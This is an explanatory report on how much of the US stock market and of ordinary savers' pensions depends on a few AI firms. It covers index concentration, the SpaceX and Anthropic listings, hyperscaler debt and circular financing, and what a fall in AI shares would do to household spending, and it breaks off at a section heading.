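# Stock Market Dependence on a Few AI Firms: Financial Risk, Political Pressure and Investor Oversight

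## How much of the stock market and of people's savings depends on a few AI firms?

Since 2022, a growing part of the US stock market's value has come from a small group of companies whose share prices depend heavily on artificial intelligence (AI), because they sell either AI or what others need to build it. These AI-linked firms include chip makers such as Nvidia, cloud computing companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic. Millions of people own shares in them through workplace pensions without having chosen them. This dependence raises the questions of what a large fall in AI share prices would do to the economy, whether fear of such a fall keeps governments from regulating AI, and whether investors, who own the firms, can make them safer. Answering these questions requires some idea of how much money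 is at stake and whose it is.

### Shares, indexes and index funds

A share is part-ownership of a company. Shareholders have a claim on whatever profit remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes, and most can vote at its annual meeting. A bond is a loan that investors make to a company or government in return for fixed interest and repayment on a set date. If a company fails, its bondholders are paid from what is left before its shareholders are. Shares are therefore riskier than bonds, and their prices move much more when opinions about the company's future change.

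A company's market value, or market capitalisation, is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The price is that of the latest trade, and only a small fraction of the shares changes hands on any day, so market value is an estimate. Nobody ever paid the whole sum, and the owners could not collect it if they all sold at once. When a company loses $100 billion of market value, its owners are poorer on paper, although no cash has disappeared. The loss still affects how much they feel able to spend and borrow.

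A stock index is an average of the share prices on a chosen list. S&P Dow Jones Indices runs the best-known US index, the S&P 500, which covers 500 large companies. A company's index weight is its percentage of the list's total value. On 7 May 2026, Nvidia had a weight of 7.78%, Apple 6.41%, Microsoft 4.59% and Amazon 4.36%, while the two kinds of share in Alphabet, Google's parent, totalled 7.19% (*S&P 500 Companies By Weight*, 2026). If Nvidia's price rises by 10% and no other price changes, the index rises by about 0.78%.

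Most indexes weight a company by the value of its free float, the shares that the public can trade. If a company has a billion shares at $100 each and its founders keep 400 million of them off the market, its market value is $100 billion, but its weight is based on a free float of $60 billion. The difference is usually small for companies that have been public for decades, but it can be very large for one that has just gone public.

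An index fund holds every company in its index in proportion to the company's weight, and its manager does not judge which shares are cheap. When Nvidia's share price doubles, Nvidia's part of the fund grows without the manager buying or selling anything. At the weights of May 2026, $7.78 of every $100 a saver adds goes to Nvidia, whatever its share price. Such funds, often called passive, own roughly a quarter of the S&P 500, according to a May 2026 essay by Hera Hyeonseo Lee in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

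### The AI share of the market

AI companies accounted for about half of the S&P 500's value in late June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The Bank identified AI companies from the holdings of investment funds that specialise in AI. It used the index's June 2026 membership for the earlier dates too, so the share rose because AI companies grew in value much faster than the others, not because companies joined or left the index. However, specialist funds are likely to own companies whose value AI has already raised, and a list chosen this way will tend to show a rising share.

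Other lists of AI-related companies produce similar shares. The Bank of England staff analysis *All chips in!* (2025) used a list from the bank JP Morgan of 30 companies heavily affected by AI, in industries ranging from technology to property and electricity. Their share of the S&P 500 rose from roughly 26% in late 2022 to 44% in October 2025. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026), the market analyst Jim Bianco put the share at 48.68% for 41 companies, using a classification by Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan. The list contains 29 companies directly in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Bianco concedes that no list is perfect. Removing the eight utilities, whose place on the list is debatable, would change the total little, because all the utilities in the S&P 500 together make up only a few per cent of it.

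A cruder measure is the ten largest companies' share of the index, whatever they do. Carlson (2026), in *It's a Concentrated World*, put it at almost 40% in early September 2026, against 17% in 2015. Greenberg (2026), in *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*, had reported a record 43% in July. Lee gives nearly 41% for 2025 and about 19% for 2015. Counting on different days would be expected to produce differences of this size, and the treatment of Alphabet's two share classes can also change the result. Lee observes that nearly all of the ten are nonetheless technology companies close to AI.

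Lee also notes that the ten accounted for only 32% of the index's earnings in 2025. Because they made up 41% of its value, investors were paying nearly one and a half times as much for a dollar of profit at these companies as for a dollar elsewhere in the index. That is reasonable if their profits are going to grow faster, but it also means that a good part of their weight in the index depends on expected profit growth.

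Because the S&P 500 makes up around half the value of all the world's listed shares, the Bank of England's figure implies that American AI companies alone are about a quarter of the world's stock market. The Bank found that the AI share had also risen since 2022 in the main indexes of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but had stayed low and roughly flat in the UK's. Taiwan's and South Korea's markets depend on one or two chip makers more than the American market depends on any one or two companies. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's processors, accounts for over 40% of Taiwan's TAIEX index, according to The Economist's *Lies, damned lies and stock markets*. Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips, make up nearly half of South Korea's KOSPI, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. On one Friday in the spring of 2026, TSMC's shares rose 4.3% and the TAIEX rose 2.7%. At a weight of 40%, TSMC alone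 accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of the index's rise.

The low British figure should not reassure British savers much, because it covers companies listed in London, and where a company is listed is a poor guide to who owns it. Anyone whose pension follows a world index has about half of it in the S&P 500, and so about a quarter in American AI companies, wherever they live.

All these counts predate the worst of the autumn 2026 fall in AI shares. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 described repeated swings since July in what investors expected AI companies to earn. AI companies' part of the index must have dropped, since the rest of the market fell less, but even a large fall in their prices would reduce it only modestly. If Bianco's 41 companies lost 15% of their value while every other share stood still, their part of the index would go from 48.7%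 to about 45%. A loss of 25% would take it to about 42%. They would have to lose about two thirds of their value, with other shares unchanged, to bring it back to a quarter, its level in 2022.

### Earlier peaks

Markets have depended on a few companies before. Bianco compared his 49% figure with past peaks in a chart by Michael Hartnett of Bank of America and found that only nineteenth-century railroads had peaked higher. The comparison slightly overstates how unusual the current boom is, because Bianco replaced Hartnett's figure for it with one based on a broader basket but left the older figures unchanged. A wider definition of the dot-com sector, for example, would have raised its peak too.

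The International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared the stock market of October 2025 with the dot-com bubble, the surge and collapse of internet shares around the year 2000. The information technology sector made up 35% of the S&P 500, much the same as in the late 1990s, as The Irish Times' *Stock market 'concentration risk' now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* reported. But seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up 33% of the index, and the IMF judged the concentration risk substantially higher than in the dot-com years.

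AT&T, the telephone monopoly, made up 9.11% of the S&P 500 in June 1965, a larger share than any company has now, and General Motors made up 7.06%, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants* (2026). The Economist's claim that no company in the history of the S&P 500 has had more impact than Nvidia is wrong by weight alone, but it may be right if one also counts how much share prices move. Nvidia's price moved by 3% in a day about thirty times in the part of the year that the article covers, and each such move shifts the whole index by about a quarter of a per cent.

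Of the ten largest companies in the index in 1965, three later went into bankruptcy proceedings, and all ten shrank to much smaller weights. General Motors first rose to a slightly higher peak of 7.23% and stayed in the index until June 2009, while AT&T left in November 2005. Other companies took their place, so people who held the index throughout did not suffer the same losses. The decline also took decades. It matters a great deal to savers whether today's leaders fade over forty years or fall together in six months, and the history of concentration does not show which to expect.

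Ben Carlson, a wealth manager who has written about concentration since 2018, thinks people worry about it too much. He cites work by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of Morgan Stanley, who found that the S&P 500 returned more than average while concentration was rising and less than average while it was falling. He adds that markets in other countries are more concentrated. Both points are sound but limited. The first is partly arithmetic, since the largest companies raise both the index and their own weights in it when they do well. Investors also can't use it to predict when concentration will stop rising, and those who worry about concentration are worried about the lower returns when it falls.

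### What concentration does to diversification

The usual reason for owning an index fund is diversification: with 500 companies, the misfortune of one hardly matters. How much protection is left when a few companies dominate? The standard tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which MSCI's *Mapping AI Exposure Across Global Markets* (2026) uses to adjust its scores for each country's AI exposure. One squares each company's weight and adds up the squares. The inverse of that sum is the effective number of stocks:

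N = 1 / Σw²

where w is the weight of each company as a fraction of the whole. If 500 companies have equal weights of 0.2%, the squares add up to 1/500 and N is 500. If a single company is the whole index, N is 1. Squaring makes the large holdings count for more, which is right, because their ups and downs are the ones that the others cannot cancel.

Suppose ten firms each make up 4% of the S&P 500 and the other 490 split the remaining 60% equally. The squared weights of the ten add up to 10 × 0.04², or 0.016, and those of the 490 add up to 490 × (0.6/490)², or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.0167, and N, which is 1 divided by that total, is about 60. By this measure, an investor who owns all 500 companies has the same protection against bad luck at a single company as someone with 60 equal holdings.

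The real index is somewhat more concentrated. On 7 May 2026, the squared weights of Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon alone added up to 0.0193. If the other 495 companies had had equal weights, the total would have been 0.0203 and the effective number 49. Their weights were unequal, so the true effective number was lower.

Sixty holdings, or even 45, would still be a respectable portfolio if the companies had nothing in common. But the formula doesn't account for what companies share, and the ten largest firms have a good deal in common. Some of Nvidia's revenue, for example, comes from Microsoft's and Amazon's spending. *All chips in!*, by Bank of England staff, describes how the shares of many AI-linked firms fell together in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far less computing power. In the extreme case where Bianco's 41 companies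 always moved in step, they would behave as one holding of 48.68%, and the effective number for the whole index could be no higher than about four. Actual AI firms are far less uniform, and the shares of a software company and a chip maker can move differently for months. Still, an effective number of 50 overstates the protection against trouble that starts in AI.

The combined weight of AI-linked firms is more useful here than the effective number. If they make up 49% of an index and lose 40% of their value, the index loses 19.6% (0.49 × 0.40), assuming other shares don't move. If the other 51% of the index fell by a tenth at the same time, the loss would be 24.7%; if it rose by a tenth, the loss would be 14.5%. Bianco reports that, over the year to October 2026, the six-month correlation between AI shares and the rest of the market turned slightly negative, so when AI shares did poorly,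 the rest tended to do better. This gives some protection in an ordinary month, but not necessarily in a panic. The Bank of England expects that a large fall in share prices could make investors pull back from risky assets in general.

### How retirement savings reach AI firms

In the US, ordinary workers' wages end up invested in Nvidia mainly through the 401(k), a retirement account that workers hold through their employer. New employees typically had to sign up and choose investments before the Pension Protection Act of 2006, which encouraged employers to enrol workers automatically and put their money into a default fund unless they asked for something else. The idea came from behavioural economics, whose proponents Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that people save more when saving is the default. The approach worked, and Lee reports that by 2024, 61% of the retirement plans administered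 by the fund company Vanguard had adopted automatic enrolment, and 94% of the workers eligible for those plans took part.

The default is usually a target-date fund. The worker or employer picks a fund named for the worker's expected retirement year, and the manager shifts the money from shares to bonds as that year approaches. In Vanguard's plans, 84% of participants had money in such funds, and 71% of those investors kept their whole account in a single one. Target-date funds generally hold shares through index funds, so each company's share of the fund's stock holdings follows its weight in the market.

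Lee writes that about forty cents of every dollar that goes into a target-date fund tracking the S&P 500 ends up with the ten largest companies. That would hold for a fund with nothing in it except the S&P 500. A real target-date fund also owns bonds and foreign shares, and the honest figure is lower. Suppose that a worker in her thirties puts in $100 and that her fund has 54% in US shares, 36% in foreign shares and 10% in bonds, a common sort of mix for someone decades from retirement. If the US part follows the S&P 500, then at Bianco's weights of October 2026:

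- $54 goes to US shares, of which about $26 goes to the 41 AI-linked firms;
- $36 goes to foreign shares, of which a few dollars go to TSMC, Samsung and the like;
- $10 goes to bonds, some of which AI companies may have issued.

More than a quarter of her contribution therefore depends on AI. If she had $100,000 in the account, a 40% fall in the American AI firms would cost her about $10,500 even if no other price changed. A colleague near retirement, with perhaps 30% in US shares, would have under 15% of his account in the same firms. He would lose about $5,800 on the same balance but have less time to earn it back.

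Neither of them made a decision about AI, which is Lee's main complaint. She also argues that savers' exposure makes it politically difficult to regulate the firms. She thinks automatic contributions keep share prices from correcting, since they arrive at the same rate whether shares are expensive or cheap. Target-date funds slightly offset this effect by rebalancing. The manager has to hold shares and bonds in set proportions, and so must sell some shares and buy bonds after a long rise in share prices, and do the reverse after a fall. But this rebalancing is only between shares and bonds, and does not reduce Nvidia's weight within the fund's US shares.

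### Who owns the shares

Automatic enrolment has spread share ownership widely but very unevenly. According to estimates in the US Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest tenth of American households held between 85% and 90% of all household-owned shares and mutual funds in 2025. The richest 1% held about half, and the poorer half of households held around 1%.

Those numbers make ownership look somewhat narrower than it is, because the accounts count 401(k) balances as pensions, a separate category in which households in the middle of the distribution have a much larger share. Including those balances would lower the top tenth's share without changing the general picture. Wealthy households would bear most of the dollar losses from a fall in AI shares, but most of the people losing money would be ordinary savers, for whom a retirement account may be the largest thing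 they own apart from a house. Economists studying how a crash affects consumer spending look mainly at the dollar losses, while politicians may care more about how many people lose money.

Foreign investors are also exposed, since they held a little under a fifth of US shares by value in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. They include pension funds, insurers, government investment funds and individuals who own world index funds.

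### How SpaceX and Anthropic entered the indexes

An index changes as companies grow, shrink, merge and go public. In 2026 two very large AI-linked firms sold shares to the public for the first time, in initial public offerings (IPOs), and index providers had to decide how soon index funds would buy them.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI lab xAI, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026 with an offering of about $75 billion, then the largest in history. Nasdaq competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings and also runs the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on its exchange. Before SpaceX listed, Nasdaq cut the wait for large new companies to join the index from three months to 15 trading days and dropped its requirement for a minimum free float, the share of stock available for public trading. In *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*,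 AI newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) says SpaceX had reportedly made early entry to the index a condition of choosing Nasdaq. SpaceX joined on 7 July, and index-tracking funds, which Parekh compares to force-fed geese, had to buy an estimated $8.5 billion of its shares.

Anthropic followed on 19 November, selling shares at $83 each and raising a record sum of more than $81 billion. A private sale of another $26 billion at the same price took the total above $100 billion. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion* (FitzGerald, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, fell to $81.91 on 24 November during the general sell-off in AI stocks, and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, which implies a value of roughly $2 trillion.

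The rules that determine when funds buy differ considerably between index providers, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic's dates also depended on the calendar. Its listing fell so close to the December reviews at Nasdaq and FTSE Russell that both could include it in those reviews, according to a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard as *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).

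| Index | Wait for a very large new listing | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar US indexes | 5 trading days | Late November 2026, under the rule |
| MSCI | About 10 trading days | 30 November 2026 |
| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days | 11 December 2026, after the close |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days for a company that would rank in the top 40, otherwise about 3 months | 21 December 2026, before the open |
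| S&P 500 | 12 months, then a profit test and a committee's approval | Late 2027 at the earliest |

The S&P 500 is the exception that matters most to savers. On 30 April 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices asked investors whether it should halve the 12-month wait for very large companies. On 4 June it decided against the change because exceptions "should not be granted solely based on market capitalization". To join, a company must also have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. That could keep Anthropic out for longer than a year, since it lost about $81 billion in the first half of 2026. SpaceX cannot enter before June 2027.

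Funds that have bought Anthropic made small first purchases relative to its size, because indexes that weight by free float count only the shares open to public trading. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised from the public is about 5% of its $1.5 trillion value. Vanguard estimated before the listing that Anthropic would start at 0.05% to 0.15% of its total US stock market fund. If all the shares were open to trading, the same estimates would imply a weight of 1% to 2%. Founders, staff and early investors must hold their shares for a fixed period after an IPO, called a lock-up. The first restrictions, on as many as 303 million shares, end on 15 December, which alone could increase the number of shares in public hands by nearly a third. As each batch is released, Anthropic's weight will rise and index funds will buy more.

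A purchase that is small for an index fund can still be a large part of the shares on sale. Analysts at Berenberg, a German bank, thought that index funds of all kinds might buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic within a month. Another firm, Intropic, estimated the purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the IPO. JPMorgan expects Nasdaq-100 funds alone to buy more than $12 billion. So Vanguard is right to tell its clients that their exposure is modest, and Parekh is also right that such large purchases, by funds that have no choice, help support the price.

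For now, an S&P 500 fund holds no shares in either company, and the estimates that put AI at about half of the index exclude both. The fund does own part of Anthropic indirectly, through Amazon and Google, which are among the largest companies in the index. Each will hold more than 5% of Anthropic once its existing investments convert into shares.

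## Who finances the AI build-out, and how are the firms tied together?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known in the industry as hyperscalers, build most AI data centres. Until recently they paid for buildings and chips with earnings from advertising, software, online shopping and cloud computing. Since 2025 their spending has grown faster than those earnings, and they have turned to lenders. Savers who own shares in these companies through an index fund now often lend to them as well, through a bond fund, a pension scheme or a life insurer.

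### From profits to borrowing

Capital spending is money a company puts into things that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Free cash flow is the cash left from its ordinary business after that spending, and it has to cover dividends, share buybacks and debt repayments. The table shows combined figures from the five companies' published accounts, rounded and in billions of dollars.

| Year | Cash from ordinary business | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
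|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 290 | 130 | 160 |
| 2022 | 290 | 160 | 130 |
| 2023 | 380 | 155 | 225 |
| 2024 | 480 | 240 | 240 |
| 2025 | 600 | 410 | 190 |
| 2026 | not yet known | about 700 (March forecast) | not yet known |

The 2026 forecast comes from *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper. The spending figures include some non-AI costs, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the growth. Cash from ordinary business grew by a quarter in 2025. If it did so again in 2026, it would reach $750 billion, leaving only $50 billion after spending of $700 billion. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash from ordinary business in 2025, at about $35 billion compared with about $22 billion.

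The plans also keep growing. In December 2025, analysts expected the five to spend less than $600 billion in 2028, and by June 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England. A company that can't cover this spending from its own cash has to sell new shares or borrow. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion from new shares in the second quarter of 2026. Borrowing is usually cheaper for a company with a strong credit rating, and it doesn't reduce existing shareholders' share of the profits. In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending would exceed $5 trillion over five years, with outside investors supplying about half, mostly as debt.

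### Bonds, private loans and securitised rents

Most of the hyperscalers' own borrowing is through investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The Bank of England reported in July that the five accounted for 3% of outstanding US dollar investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, but over 15% of new issues between January and early May 2026. At the time, Barclays expected them to issue $240 billion over the year, while the six largest American banks together typically issue $150 billion to $170 billion of senior debt.

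The Bank's November estimate was higher. It expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total and around 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The 8% is lower than the earlier 15% because it covers bonds in every currency and the whole year. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve put the share at about 31%, counting every company that borrows for advanced computing and leaving banks' bonds out of the total.

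Investors have bought all this debt without much trouble. However, Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told two members of the European Parliament in November that heavy issuance had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. She added that the effects on similar companies' bonds had so far been small and temporary.

High-yield bonds come from borrowers with weaker credit ratings, who pay more interest because lenders think they are more likely to default. In AI, these borrowers tend to be data-centre developers and "neoclouds", smaller companies that buy chips and rent out computing power. AI companies made up 1% of JP Morgan's high-yield index at the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, they issued 41% of new US high-yield bonds, excluding those that only refinanced older debt. A fund that owned almost no AI debt in January could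 therefore own a lot by the summer.

Private credit is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or through the public bond market. The Bank cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. These loans can be tailored to an unusual project, but they rarely trade, so no market price falls when investors begin to doubt them.

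Lenders can also securitise a data centre's rents. They place the leases in a separate company, which sells bonds and repays them from the tenants' payments. Investors in the senior slice are paid first, and those in the junior slices accept more risk for more interest. Morgan Stanley expects these asset-backed securities, along with similar bonds backed by commercial mortgages, to supply part of the money for data centres between 2026 and 2028. The bonds' safety depends mainly on the tenant, so a twenty-year lease to Microsoft is much better backing than a five-year lease to a start-up.

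### Borrowing that does not appear as debt

A hyperscaler can also use a data centre that another company has borrowed to build. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana works this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of a special purpose vehicle, a joint venture set up only to hold the project, and Meta owns the rest. The venture sold bonds with an A+ rating and a yield of 6.58%, and Meta rents the site from it. Under the terms Meta announced in October 2025, it can leave after four years, but if it leaves during the first sixteen, it may have to compensate the venture, up to a limit, for a fall in the site's value.

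Investors lend because of Meta's rent and guarantee, yet the full debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. More generally, US accounting rules let a company leave a lease off its balance sheet until it starts using the building or equipment. The ECB considers such promises debt in economic terms, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

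Three central banks added up these promises in November 2026, each with a different list of companies.

| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Over $1 trillion of leases yet to start; over $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts | Over $3 trillion |
| ECB | The same seven and Anthropic | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |
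| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Off-balance-sheet commitments and existing debt | Just over $4 trillion |

A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the Bank of England's list, which includes SpaceX.

Much of this money will pay for computing that the companies expect to use and sell, so the totals are not forecasts of losses. They also overstate the burden compared with ordinary debt, because the Fed did not discount future payments to their present value. At 5% interest, $100 due in ten years is worth only about $61 today. A guarantee may also never cost anything. Even so, $4 trillion is nearly seven times the cash that the five hyperscalers' businesses generated in 2025. The ECB is concerned that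 if earnings disappoint, the debt would gradually move onto the companies' balance sheets, and their credit ratings would suffer just when they needed to borrow.

### Circular financing, step by step

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In November 2025 Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind:

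1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
3. Azure runs Anthropic's models on Nvidia's chips, which Microsoft buys from Nvidia.

Up to half of Anthropic's bill could therefore come from the two companies that earn revenue from it. Suppose Microsoft invests its $5 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on Azure. Microsoft does not count the investment as a cost, because it has exchanged cash for shares, but it counts Anthropic's $5 billion payment as revenue. If running the service costs $3 billion, Microsoft reports a profit of $2 billion, although it has $3 billion less cash than at the start and a stake in Anthropic that may not be worth what it paid. If investors expected that profit every year and valued Microsoft at 25 times its profits, they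 would add $50 billion to its market value.

Reported profits can also rise when an AI lab's valuation goes up, because companies that own shares in the lab may have to record the increase in their stakes as income, even if they have sold nothing. The ECB noted that "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon comes from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. A saver who looks only at net profit could mistake these gains for growth in advertising or cloud sales.

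The labs' purchase commitments are far larger than the investments in them. In autumn 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and it had reportedly signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle. Spread over six years, the three contracts would cost nearly $100 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, and Anthropic's was $4 billion, according to Ramzanali. Revenue at both has grown quickly since, and it needs to, because the cloud companies are ordering chips and signing leases based on these contracts.

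If an AI lab could not pay its cloud provider, the provider would lose revenue that investors had counted on, and its stake in the lab would fall in value. The provider would still owe rent on data centres and payment for the chips it had ordered. It could rent the capacity to other customers, which would be easy in a shortage but hard if the whole industry had overestimated demand. It would probably order fewer chips, so Nvidia would lose sales as well as part of the value of its own stake in the lab. Data-centre developers whose leases came up for renewal might not find tenants, and their lenders would take losses. The Bank of England expects that a shock could lower earnings forecasts at many AI companies at once for similar reasons.

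### Is supplier investment ordinary?

Companies have long helped customers buy their products. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for jets. A supplier that buys shares in a customer instead of lending to it does not add to the customer's debt, and takes the loss itself if the customer fails. Nvidia and Microsoft are profitable enough to absorb losses of $10 billion and $5 billion respectively on their investments in Anthropic. Anthropic no longer depends on their money, having raised more than $100 billion in its November 2026 share sales. A supplier's investment does not inflate demand if the customer would have bought the same computing anyway.

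Critics point to the telephone equipment maker Lucent, which lent billions of dollars to start-up phone companies in the late 1990s so that they could buy its products, and lost much of the money when they failed. Ramzanali accepts that suppliers have long lent to customers but thinks it is new for them to buy shares in customers on the present scale. His claim that all the largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of each other is too strong, because most of the stakes are held by suppliers in labs and neoclouds. Even so, one lab's failure could hurt several of the largest companies in the S&P 500 at once.

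Whether the arrangement can last depends on how much customers outside the circle pay for AI. JP Morgan's analysts estimated in late 2025 that the industry would need $650 billion of yearly revenue to justify $5 trillion of investment, while the consultancy Bain put the need at $2 trillion, so the target is uncertain. Circular financing also makes underlying demand hard to gauge, as Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wrote in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026).

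### Long loans and short-lived chips

AI debt has tended to run for more than ten years because insurers and other buyers of long bonds prefer long maturities. AI chips may not earn much for that long. A company that borrows $10 billion for chips and repays $1 billion a year will still owe $5 billion after five years. If the chips then rent for little, the company has to repay the rest from other income or find a new lender.

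According to the Bank of England, this mismatch has been limited so far because most of the debt has paid for buildings and their equipment, not the chips inside. But a data centre can also become outdated if it cannot support the latest chips. JP Morgan estimates that chips alone may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years.

Reported profits also depend on how long companies expect their chips to last. A company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it, and each year's share is called depreciation. Chips that cost $100 billion reduce profits by about $17 billion a year over six years, or $33 billion a year over three. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that the true life was two to three years. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by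 $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases a better chip about once a year, which supports his argument, and Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025.

Meta instead lengthened its assumption to five and a half years, but this is weak evidence of how long chips last, because assuming a longer life raises reported profits. Rents are a better guide. The chief executive of CoreWeave, a neocloud, said in late 2025 that customers had booked all of its A100 chips, a design from 2020. He added that when the contract on a batch of newer H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave has an obvious interest in arguing that older chips hold their value. Even if his figures are accurate, they come from a time of shortage, while lenders would have to sell a failed borrower's chips in a glut. The Bank of England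 considers the evidence mixed.

Chip makers carry some of this risk. To help customers borrow, they often guarantee a minimum resale value for chips pledged as security, as 樊 (2026) explains in *美联储重磅报告*, an account of the Fed's findings for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The guarantee protects the lender as long as the chip maker can pay. If demand for chips fell, the maker would lose sales and also have to make payments on its guarantees.

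### Who holds the debt in the end

Insurers, pension funds and mutual funds hold much of the world's investment-grade debt, so they are likely buyers of the hyperscalers' bonds. Bond index funds buy automatically, generally in proportion to the debt each company has outstanding, so a company that borrows more takes up more of the fund. An older saver who has moved from shares into bonds is therefore still exposed to AI companies, although the risk is smaller.

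High-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies (US funds that lend to smaller firms) hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt. Ramzanali points out that private credit also draws on the public's savings, because the lenders manage money for pension schemes, insurers and retirement accounts.

The Fed found that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-center developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. This figure measures how much business the banks do with these borrowers, not how much they would lose. Lending to Microsoft is about as safe as corporate lending gets, but a loan to a private credit fund is less transparent because the bank depends on the loans the fund has made to others. The ECB believes euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall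 in AI assets, but it thinks losses could reach them through their links with other lenders.

Nobody has a reliable total for AI borrowing. The Fed put outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion in October 2026 and said that private deals make the full amount harder to measure. Estimates of new borrowing in 2026 also differ. One market estimate for the year was $599 billion, while the Fed had counted over $680 billion by October. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) attributes the difference to definitions and coverage. The Fed includes some privately sold securities and leaves out others. Finding out who would lose money if a particular data centre lost its tenant is even harder, because that depends on leases and guarantees that outsiders may never see.

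Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that this opacity can worsen a sell-off because investors don't know where the risk lies. Investors who suspect that some funds have made bad loans, but can't tell which, have reason to pull out of all of them. The Bank of England is testing how stress would spread through private markets and plans to publish its full findings in the second quarter of 2027.

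## What would a large fall in AI share prices do to the economy?

US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, but the economy kept growing. They fell 57% between October 2007 and March 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s. The damage depends more on whether the people losing money had borrowed, and on how much spending stops as a result, than on the size of the fall. A fall in AI shares could affect the rest of the economy through household spending, AI companies' investment, the cost of credit, forced selling by indebted funds, and government bond markets.

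### Household wealth

People who feel poorer spend less. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually express it in cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth. At 3 cents, a $20 trillion loss would cut consumption by $600 billion a year, which is about 3% of American consumer spending and 2% of output. At the same rate, a worker whose retirement account lost $10,500 would spend about $315 less a year.

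Most published estimates of how much yearly spending rises with each extra dollar of household wealth lie between 3 and 6 cents. Morris Davis and Michael Palumbo, then economists at the Federal Reserve, gave that range in 2001 from national statistics. National data make the effect hard to isolate, because good news about the economy raises share prices and spending together even if neither causes the other. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek avoided this problem in 2021 by comparing US counties whose residents owned many shares with counties whose residents owned few. When the market rose, employment and pay at local businesses such as shops and restaurants grew more in the counties with more shares, while industries that sell to the whole country showed no such difference. From this they calculated a rate of 3.2 cents. JP Morgan estimated in October 2025 that 30 AI stocks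 had added about $5 trillion to household wealth in a year and $180 billion to yearly spending, or roughly 3.5 cents per dollar.

How much spending falls for each dollar lost also depends on who owns the shares. Using Swedish tax records, Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi found that households in the poorer half spent about 23 cents of each dollar of share gains, while the wealthiest 30% spent about 3 cents. But the poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of household shares. If that poorer half cut spending by 23 cents per dollar lost and all other owners cut it by 3 cents, the average cut would be 3.2 cents. A crash could therefore hurt small savers badly, but their spending cuts would add little to the fall in total spending.

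If households cut annual spending by 6 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, the $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $1.2 trillion a year, so the estimate depends as much on this rate as on the size of the crash. Spending takes a year or two to adjust, and people who expect prices to recover may hardly cut back.

### Cancelled investment

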